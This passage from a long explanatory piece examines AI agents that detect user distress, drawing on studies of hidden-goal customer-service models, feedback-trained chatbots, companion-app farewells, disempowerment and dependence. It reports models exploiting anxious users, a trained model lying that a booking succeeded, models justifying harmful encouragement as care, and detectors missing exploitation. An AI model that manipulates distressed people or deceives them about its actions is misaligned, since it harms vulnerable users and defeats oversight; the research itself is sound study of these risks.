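Four questions help to separate acceptable suggestions from unacceptable ones. Would the operator be willing to tell Ana how and why the agent made the suggestion? Would she endorse the suggestion later, knowing all the facts? Can she undo the result? Whose interest does the suggestion serve?

In the original scene, the hospital pays for the agent, and Ana can rebook the session. The suggestion falls short only on openness, because the message doesn't mention the pulse reading that prompted it.

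Now suppose an insurer supplies the app and saves money on every session a patient cancels. The wording hasn't changed, and the advice might be right. But Ana now has a good reason to discount it that she doesn't know about. If she learned of the arrangement later, she would probably feel that someone had used her fear to save money.

In the next case, the hospital is back in charge but the recommendation is different. Calling the nurse would take the patient five minutes, but skipping tonight's blood thinner, which patients often take after this operation to prevent clots, could do damage that no later message would repair. Permanent effects don't by themselves make a suggestion manipulative, but they make being wrong about anything else more serious. Ding and colleagues include consent, reversibility and user control among the constraints that an agent's interventions should satisfy.

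Finally, suppose the agent explains its suggestion by saying, "Your pulse is higher than usual and you slept badly. If you're worried about physiotherapy you can postpone it, though that may slow your recovery." This short explanation lets Ana challenge the suggestion. She might attribute her pulse to the coffee, or decide that recovery matters more.

Disclosure has limits. Even if the insurer's app stated openly that the insurer saves money when she cancels, a frightened person might cancel anyway. The influence could still be undue, even though it was no longer hidden.

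Her later approval is not conclusive either, because a message that persuaded her she was anxious may also have persuaded her that postponing was wise. It would be safer to ask her when she is calm which suggestions she wants when she is distressed.

### Whether distress makes people easier to sway

An agent that detects distress may pick up when a particular person is frightened or low, which most salespeople can only guess. *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, a chapter on emotion recognition, argues that software able to read emotions accurately and predict the actions that follow them could restrict people's agency so much that it becomes hard to call them autonomous. In *On manipulation by emotional AI* (2024), a survey of 2,068 UK adults, large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and through toys that respond to emotion.

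The argument holds only if agents use people's distress when they have a reason to, and if distressed people are easier to influence. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as customer-service assistants. They wrote 540 everyday decisions between two options, in fields including health, insurance and travel. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then gave it a hidden instruction to get the customer to choose the other one. In some messages the customer claimed to be very anxious and unable to think clearly, while in matching messages the customer was calm and had plenty of time.

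Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had previously advised against, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. In the nine open models, anxiety raised by 6.7 percentage points the share of replies that used the customer's state as a reason or a pressure to accept. The increase was 11.6 points when the instruction offered a score for success and told the model to consider what the customer feared. For the newest Gemini model in the test, it was 19.4 points even without that incentive.

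About 70% of the sentences that exploited distress offered emotional relief by implying that people could stop worrying if they chose a particular option. Ana's agent does much the same when it suggests postponing physiotherapy.

Two of OpenAI's models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the hidden goal, and GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies but did not significantly target customers who were anxious or short of money. The behaviour is therefore avoidable. Its extent also depends on the instructions. When Jiang and colleagues told the open models to conceal the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the models no longer exploited anxious customers more than others, but they still exploited money worries.

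These results describe what models write, not whether anxious people give in more often. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing that. In the study, 233 people made imaginary decisions with an AI adviser, either financial ones about purchases or emotional ones about problems such as a conflict with someone. Neutral advisers tried to help, while manipulative advisers had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option. In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option about 42% of the time with a manipulative adviser and 12.8% with a neutral one, compared with about 60% and 28.3% in the financial decisions.

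The adviser's hidden aim increased harmful choices by roughly 30 points in both financial and emotional decisions, so the two look about equally exposed. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are less easily swayed in emotional matters, but people also made harmful choices more often in financial matters when the adviser was neutral. The paper's abstract gives that neutral financial rate as 35.8%, which would make the financial effect slightly the smaller of the two. People were also worse at spotting the influence in emotional decisions, where fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with up to 29% in financial ones.

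Discussing an emotional subject does not necessarily upset a person, and the researchers had screened out anyone whose health might make the study distressing. Older experiments suggest that relief may increase compliance more than fear does. In 1998 Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat reported that jaywalkers who heard a police whistle, then found that no officer was after them, agreed more readily to a stranger's request. People whose fear continued did not show the same increase in compliance. An agent that names a worry and offers to remove its cause could produce the same sequence of fear and relief, and so make the user more likely to agree to its next request.

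An agent that detects distress can plausibly identify when someone is most open to influence. Nobody has shown this by comparing how the same people respond to the same AI suggestion when distressed and when calm.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

The insurer's app depends on a written instruction, but training can produce similar behaviour without one. Developers often adjust a model to produce more of the replies people approve of, and some people approve of replies that are bad for them.

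The classic demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

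In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. When all the users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward such encouragement. Those users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave the others proper advice.

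If 98 users in 100 reward good advice and 2 reward encouragement, a model that gives everyone good advice pleases only 98. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it rewards and please all 100. Training therefore favours the second model, even if no one intends to harm the 2 users who reward encouragement.

The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather, which is harder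 to detect.

The experiment used only simulated users, which were cruder than real people. The model is also tiny by today's standards, although the effect also appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The account of the incentive has lasted, though, and later work has added to it in two ways.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the targeting of susceptible users and compared it with training in which the user's aim is hidden from the model, as it usually is when developers train models to be empathetic. In theory, a model that can't tell users apart will settle on behaviour that suits the average user. The danger is then a lower standard of behaviour towards all users, as the title suggests. If so, an agent that can detect distress has the kind of information that leads a model to target particular users instead.

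The other comes from practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot with real users, found that thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They often didn't give one to an early clarifying question, so a model of their ratings favoured long answers over questions. A distress-detecting agent trained that way would learn to stop asking Ana why her pulse was up. The developers now use the ratings only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

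*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models built around users' well-being, describes how a chatbot can go from comforting users to agreeing with them. In reported cases of delusion, users expressed fear or doubt about what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of offering an ordinary explanation.

Pulse readings can mislead an agent, as ratings can. An agent that learns from Ana's pulse will learn that avoidance works, because cancelling a frightening appointment calms people quickly. This effect will be strongest for the most frightened patients, who may be the ones who most need to go.

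### When the user says goodbye

The best-documented case of emotional pressure in commercial products comes from companion apps, though it targets users who are leaving, whether or not they are distressed. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

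They then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. We can't tell from the audit whether any company designed the replies or whether they emerged from training and role-play, but the Flourish result shows that an app can do without them.

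To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, which used a plainer neutral reply, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
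|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and enjoyment didn't explain it. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. With the others, anger led people to write back, often to object. In 250 conversations that continued, 75.4% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

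Readers rated the most effective reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit, complain or hold the company liable. Customer complaints will therefore restrain crude tactics but not subtle ones.

An extra 80 seconds of chat is a small harm, and these participants had no bond with the character. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so that tactic doesn't require a bond. Guilt played no measurable part in the short chats, but it might after months of daily comfort from a character.

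### Influence that users ask for

Most of the influence in ordinary conversations looks more like help than trickery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

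A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot has severe potential to distort their view of reality. One that decides who is right in a marriage may distort the user's value judgements, and one that writes the break-up message may distort their actions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action their values didn't support appeared in 0.018%.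 Some people had sent a message the chatbot wrote and regretted it at once, and one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me". The rates for false beliefs and unsupported actions are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential to disempower them, and more often seemed to actually do so. This fits the idea that distress makes people easier to influence. It could also mean that people in crisis ask the AI to make more decisions for them, or that the classifier rates their conversations differently. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

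In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, but it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward it for errors that users don't notice.

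To test part of that worry, Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the rest, so using such a scorer neither adds much to the problem nor corrects it.

In nearly all of the conversations that risked distorting value judgements, the user had asked for the AI's verdict. Ana's case is different because she had asked for nothing. A person who requests an opinion has at least chosen the adviser and the question, but a proactive agent chooses the question and when to raise it, as well as the answer.

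### Why patients are a separate case

Illness makes people easier to influence. Lord Donaldson observed that pain and poor sleep make it harder to weigh reasons, and a patient often can't judge medical advice without relying on whoever gave it. Sharma and colleagues use the doctor as their example of someone with the potential to disempower, since doctors control treatment and much of what patients understand about their own health. Doctors are therefore trained in ethics and have a duty to act in the patient's interest. An AI agent can hold a similar position without belonging to a profession that could discipline it.

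Patients may also hesitate to refuse an agent the hospital supplied. Ana might worry that ignoring the agent will make staff see her as difficult, even if no nurse ever looks at the messages.

She may also mistake it for a therapist. In Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, users most often treated the chatbot as a substitute therapist. Bioethicists have long described a similar confusion, the therapeutic misconception, in which volunteers in medical research assume that every procedure is meant for their own benefit. People have good reason to lower their guard with a therapist, who has a duty to put them first. A patient who treats an agent the same way extends that trust to whoever wrote its instructions.

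In one exchange in the study by Jiang and colleagues, a customer was considering a second opinion before spinal surgery. The model had a hidden instruction to discourage this, which described the goal as company policy approved by management and the legal team. The model talked the customer out of the second opinion and cited the policy as a reason. A patient may take "our policy" from a clinic's assistant as medical advice.

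Gentler pressure to take medicine can still be wrong. If Ana has decided to stop a painkiller because it makes her confused, one reminder does no harm, but a fifth that mentions how worried her family must be is an attempt to wear her down over a decision she is entitled to make. An agent that can't tell forgetting from refusing will do this even without a hidden motive.

Commercial conflicts are plainest in decisions about spending. In the open models that Jiang and colleagues tested, anxiety raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the hidden goal was to promote a costlier or faster option. A patient awake at two in the morning with a racing pulse is a likely buyer of a premium plan or a private scan, and an app that makes its money from upgrades can detect that state from its readings.

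Outsiders would find this hard to police. The best detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained identified exploitative replies with 83% accuracy, but missed more of these replies when the customer was vulnerable. Sentences that exploit fear and sentences that soothe it use mostly the same words. When the model was hiding its goal, the detectors could barely distinguish pressure that came from the company's instructions from pressure that came from the model itself.

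There is little direct evidence on patients. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with vulnerable health, and De Freitas and colleagues tested the general public. Akbulut and colleagues included a health task in their experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, but the participants were crowdworkers choosing between two fictitious food supplements. A Gemini model instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than information cards did. When given only a hidden goal, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. These results are mildly reassuring about healthy people with little at stake, but they don't show what would happen to someone in pain who is making a decision about their body on the advice of their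 hospital's software.

### When silence is worse

Despite these risks, an agent should sometimes make suggestions to people in distress. Urging a suicidal person to ring a crisis line also influences someone whose judgement is impaired, but an agent that recognised the danger and kept quiet to respect that person's autonomy would be neglecting them. Sharma and colleagues accept that immediate safety should come first for users in acute crisis, and that putting empowerment ahead of it could itself do harm.

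The answers to the four questions from Ana's case mostly support them. An agent can be open about why it is urging the call, and the call serves the person's interest. Calling a helpline limits the person's later choices very little, especially compared with suicide, which ends them all. It is harder to predict whether the person will later endorse being urged to call, but they can only judge that if they survive.

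Good intentions don't justify every method. Suppose the agent falsely claims that a counsellor is waiting and will be hurt if the person doesn't ring. The lie might get the person to ring that night, and some people would defend it for that reason. But it would also teach the person that the agent lies to them when they are desperate, which could be fatal the next time. The agent can get much of the same benefit honestly by telling the person what it has noticed, that it may be wrong, and that somebody is available to talk now.

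An agent's claim to be acting for the person's own good also deserves some suspicion. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out private reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being. A real emergency gives an agent a reason to urge someone more strongly to get help, but not to steer them to the clinic that pays for the app.

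## How repeated comfort can turn into dependence

A single kind message is unlikely to change Ana much. If the agent on her watch sends one every bad morning for a year, each message may help, but she may end the year less able to get through a bad morning without one.

### The cycle

Researchers often explain this dependence as a cycle. A distressed person turns to the agent and quickly feels better. People tend to repeat whatever has just relieved them, so the person turns to the agent sooner next time. They then get less practice at calming down alone and spend less time with other people, which brings more distress and leads them back to the agent.

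| Link in the cycle | What it would mean for Ana | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distress leads to use | She opens the app when she is frightened | Surveys and users' own accounts |
| Use brings relief | She feels calmer after a chat | Experiments, mostly on mood or loneliness soon afterwards |
| Relief strengthens the habit | She opens the app sooner next time | Trials show growing attachment, but mixed results on habit |
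| The habit replaces coping | She stops trying the breathing exercises she knows | Almost none |
| The habit replaces people | She rings her daughter less | Two large trials in favour, one small trial with no effect |
| Both bring more distress | She has more bad mornings | Some trials found more loneliness, but none followed the whole cycle |

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue in *Tool or Companion?* that there is a similar loop in which a chatbot's flattery deepens the user's distress or mistaken beliefs. They present parts of this argument as hypotheses that still need testing.

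Of the ways repeated comfort might lead to dependence, the loss of coping skills has the least evidence. A direct test would measure how well people handle distress on their own before and after months of using an agent.

### When the agent moves first

If Ana has to open the app herself, some time passes between the fright and the comfort. In that time she might breathe slowly, wait for the fear to pass or ring her daughter. An agent that reads her pulse may send its message before she has tried any of these. If she then calms down, she will probably credit the agent, though she might have managed without it.

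An agent that messages Ana only when it detects distress gives her attention only when she is doing badly. Psychologists who treat chronic pain have worried about the same problem between people since the 1970s, when Wilbert Fordyce argued that sympathy can reinforce the behaviour it responds to, such as groaning or resting. Ana can't easily raise her pulse to get a message, but she can type that she can't cope. If the agent is silent on her good days, she may come to type this more readily without deciding to.

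Attachment theory, which describes how people use close relationships for security, distinguishes two kinds of support. A safe haven comforts someone in distress, and a secure base gives them the confidence to try things. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* (Sharma, Vohra and Vowels, 2026), a review of 130 studies, says chatbots can approximate aspects of both. An agent that contacts Ana only on bad mornings offers her little beyond a safe haven, because it never asks about the things she tries, such as the walk to the shops.

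An agent that speaks first could also weaken the cycle, for example by reminding Ana of an exercise that worked last week or suggesting that she ring her daughter. It could also reach patients who would never open the app and so have no habit to strengthen. The effect depends largely on whether people benefit from comfort they didn't ask for. According to its title, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. If that holds for agents like Ana's, unrequested comfort could do less good than requested comfort and still leave her wanting more of it.

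No long study isolates the effect of distress-triggered outreach on dependence. The ComPeer trial varied who spoke first, but it lasted only a week and included only 24 students. The four-week trial by Howe and colleagues measured stress and completed exercises, which are weak indicators of attachment.

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Auri, a companion that starts conversations and posts updates about its invented daily life. The study ran for 21 days with 96 students, though no student used Auri for more than two weeks. In one part, 42 students tried both the full system and a simpler chatbot. They rated their mood after chatting at 3.67 out of 5 with the full system and 3.24 with the simpler one, where 3 meant no change. The two versions differed in much more than who spoke first. The survey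 didn't ask about dependence, so this study also leaves open whether repeated comfort leads to it.

### Reliance, dependence and deference

Frequent use alone doesn't make someone dependent. Ana's reliance is healthy if she talks to the agent on most bad nights but still sees her friends and manages without trouble when the battery dies. It becomes emotional dependence once her coping, relationships or care suffer. Deference is a separate problem, in which she trusts the agent's reading of her feelings over her own. She might be fond of the agent without taking its guesses seriously, or feel no fondness for it and still check every morning whether it thinks she is anxious.

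*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a taxonomy that separates these patterns. It defines overreliance as reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy, but it sets no limit on the amount of comfort. It lists the harms separately from the behaviour so that researchers can check whether one accompanies the other.

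To build the taxonomy, the researchers screened 417 papers on attachment to and reliance on chatbots, kept 44, and drew from them 14 behaviours that a reader could recognise in a conversation. A separate search of 69 papers produced a list of 35 harms. They then applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out conversations that were purely role-play. Three to five people labelled each conversation, and a label counted if most of them agreed on it. The median agreement on a label, corrected for chance, was 0.76 before the labellers discussed their differences.

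One of the 14 labels is "emotional dependence", but it covers anyone who seeks comfort from the chatbot itself, whether or not other parts of their life suffer. "Emotional deference" means letting the chatbot judge things such as whether a reaction is justified or whether the user is overthinking. One user who asked about her relationship told the chatbot she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and things went badly.

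At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained 60.7% of those messages. The annotators could link harm to the chatbot in 12 conversations (10.5%). Other counts differ widely because they use different criteria. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, while OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment.

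Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up reached an F1 score of 0.70 or more. The best scores were 0.93 for deference and 0.78 for emotional dependence. No set-up found any cases of the other two, which were users saying they didn't need to talk to anyone else and users returning compulsively. These two had only six examples between them, but they are the behaviours closest to the links in the cycle about habit and lost contact.

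The scores would be worse in an app. In each test set, one message in five showed the behaviour, but in the full set of conversations only 178 of 12,726 user messages showed emotional dependence. A detector with precision and sensitivity of 0.78 in the test would have wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the messages without the behaviour. At those rates, it would find about 140 true cases across all the conversations and raise nearly 680 false alarms, so only one flag in six would be right. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the test deliberately included many hard cases. But the models could also read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which an agent deciding how to reply cannot do.

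The taxonomy is most useful as a vocabulary. It can't yet show how reliance turns into dependence, because half of the conversation histories with usable dates covered only a few hours.

### Warmer and cooler chatbots

In the best-known trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Each group used the chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

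An early version of the paper reported that voice chatbots seemed at first to ease loneliness. The revised version reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of group, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. Participants also received a daily email with a prompt to discuss, so many of the conversations began because of the study's schedule.

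In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found clearer effects by changing how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in one direction, and could adjust the vector's strength. Turning it up made the model joke, express feelings and take a personal interest in the user, while turning it down made the model formal and distant.

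In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half discussed politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their attachment increased, however. Sadness when conversations ended averaged 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month while the feeling of being understood declined. Intentions to seek AI companionship in future were also 5.8 points higher. People had come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, as also happens in addiction.

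Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern individually. They estimate that one more person would develop it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These figures should be treated with some caution because the researchers measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some may only have been sorry that the study was over.

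Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on a scale where 1 was the most relationship-seeking, and the extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, closer to the peak than to the extreme.

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who had discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed politics. This difference is tiny, but an agent that comforts people every day should improve their emotional health at least slightly.

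### With and without a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that link heavy companion use with loneliness, studies in which chatbots reduce loneliness, and studies that find no effect. The findings differ partly because the studies compare different things. Fang and Kirk mostly compared one kind of chatbot with another, which leaves open what people would have done without a chatbot.

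The largest trial to compare chatting with not chatting took place in France. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that half of 12,365 adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Osmonbekov doesn't report how large the differences were, and a trial of that size can detect very small ones. Still, the trial is stronger evidence of a link between personal chats and lost contact than any survey could provide.

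In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also reported more in-person contact (0.18). Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who responded again.

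Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for comfort, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Some said they had started asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. So an agent doesn't have to be affectionate to replace human contact. For example, if an agent tells Ana how to tape a dressing, she may not make a phone call she would have enjoyed.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the two-week group felt more competent and more in charge of their lives at the later follow-up, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. This fits the idea that relying on AI erodes people's confidence in managing alone, though feeling generally competent isn't the same as being able to calm down after a fright. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or overall well-being.

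Smaller trials found less of an effect. In a two-week trial of 296 new university students, those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Guingrich and Graziano (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming.

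That last result is a reason to be careful with claims of addiction, since people rarely worry about getting addicted to crosswords. But a trial with 183 people is probably too small to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, so it doesn't contradict the larger trials.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

A link between heavy use and loneliness may arise because lonely people have more reason to use a companion. Illness could also produce the link. While Ana is stuck at home with a new hip, she will see fewer people and have more time for the agent, so her loneliness and use could both rise even if neither affects the other. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study of people closer to her age, examines dependence and loneliness together but can't show which came first.

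Following people over time has given only limited evidence of this cycle. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain so, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. People more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the cycle, but all three measurements came from the second survey. Someone whose friends had moved away that year would show the same pattern. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later.

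The French and American trials partly answer this question because they assigned AI use at random. On average, using AI made people somewhat lonelier, so the loneliness seen among users can't all have come before their use. Loneliness could still lead people to use AI, and the two effects could reinforce each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely and then drifted further from the people around them. The trials studied adults in general, though. Patients who are in pain or housebound might respond more strongly, or they might have so little company to lose that the agent helps.

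### How relief and harm can both be real

There is good evidence that chatbots can ease loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to another person. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among the loneliest people.

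These findings are compatible with the French trial because they measure different things. A chat at nine in the evening can make Ana less lonely at half past nine. But if it replaces a call to her daughter that would have led to a Sunday visit, she may be lonelier over the week as a whole. For a patient with nobody to call, the chat doesn't replace any human contact, so the relief is a clear gain.

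The same person can also experience both effects. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. Whether such dependence does more harm than good depends partly on how long the agent remains available.

Comfort seems less likely to create dependence when it gives people something they can use on their own, such as an insight. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup, and reports a sustained fall in distress. During the session, 61.7% of users had a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a comparison group who only filled in surveys.

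In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), the same kind of support helped some patients and replaced care for another. Young adults already in treatment said romantic AI companions helped them through bad moments between therapy sessions. One man found that his companion's advice on managing stress, such as exercising, worked so well that he stopped taking his medication and left therapy. He described this as an improvement, and it may have been. But he had replaced medication and therapy, which someone was responsible for, with a companion that a company could change overnight.

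### Losing the agent

Some users grieve when a company changes or shuts down their AI companion. When the app Soulmate shut down, people described losing a relationship, and some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. *CoMPASS* (2026) points to similar grief in an online community of people with AI partners after a company replaced one version of a model with another. After such an update, the app still opens, but the character talks differently. One user in Nguyen's study complained that the chatbot had stopped sending poems and flowers.

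Restrictions can hurt in the same way. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who said it felt as if "you lost your last chance to talk to people" when their chatbot turned them away after they showed strong emotion. A company might add such a limit to protect vulnerable users, but it would turn them away when they were most distressed.

These accounts come from people who were upset enough to talk about their grief, so they can't show how common such grief is. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI had no significant effect on mood. But every participant had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached users might have refused that offer.

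Kirk's trial gives a better idea of ordinary attachment. When it ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

When an agent is withdrawn, a patient can lose practical support as well as a companion. Suppose Ana's hospital ends its contract for the agent after a year. She loses the morning messages, the reminders, the record of her bad nights and the notes to her nurse. If the nurse had stopped ringing because the agent was checking on her, nobody may be checking now. Ana may also have dropped her own ways of coping, and the friends she used to call may have got used to not hearing from her.

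Ana's doctor could also misread her symptoms after the agent disappears. Poor sleep and low mood in the following weeks might be grief at losing it, or the return of an old depression that the agent had kept under control. The two need different treatment, and a doctor who doesn't know how much Ana relied on the agent won't think to ask. Human therapists usually plan the end of treatment with the patient over several sessions. Woebot's users at least knew when the app would close, but a routine update can also change an agent without notice while the patient is still unwell.

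## Alerting family, clinicians or the police

A patient who confides mainly in an agent can reach a crisis without anyone else noticing, and a chat log may be the only record of how bad things are. Alerting another person can bring help, but it also reveals a private remark to someone who may react badly, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that lets an adult user choose one person to be alerted if the user may be at risk of suicide. Suppose Ana also uses ChatGPT and picks her daughter.

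Ana has to turn the feature on in her settings. Her daughter gets an invitation that explains the role, and the arrangement starts only if she accepts within a week. If she declines, Ana can ask someone else. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

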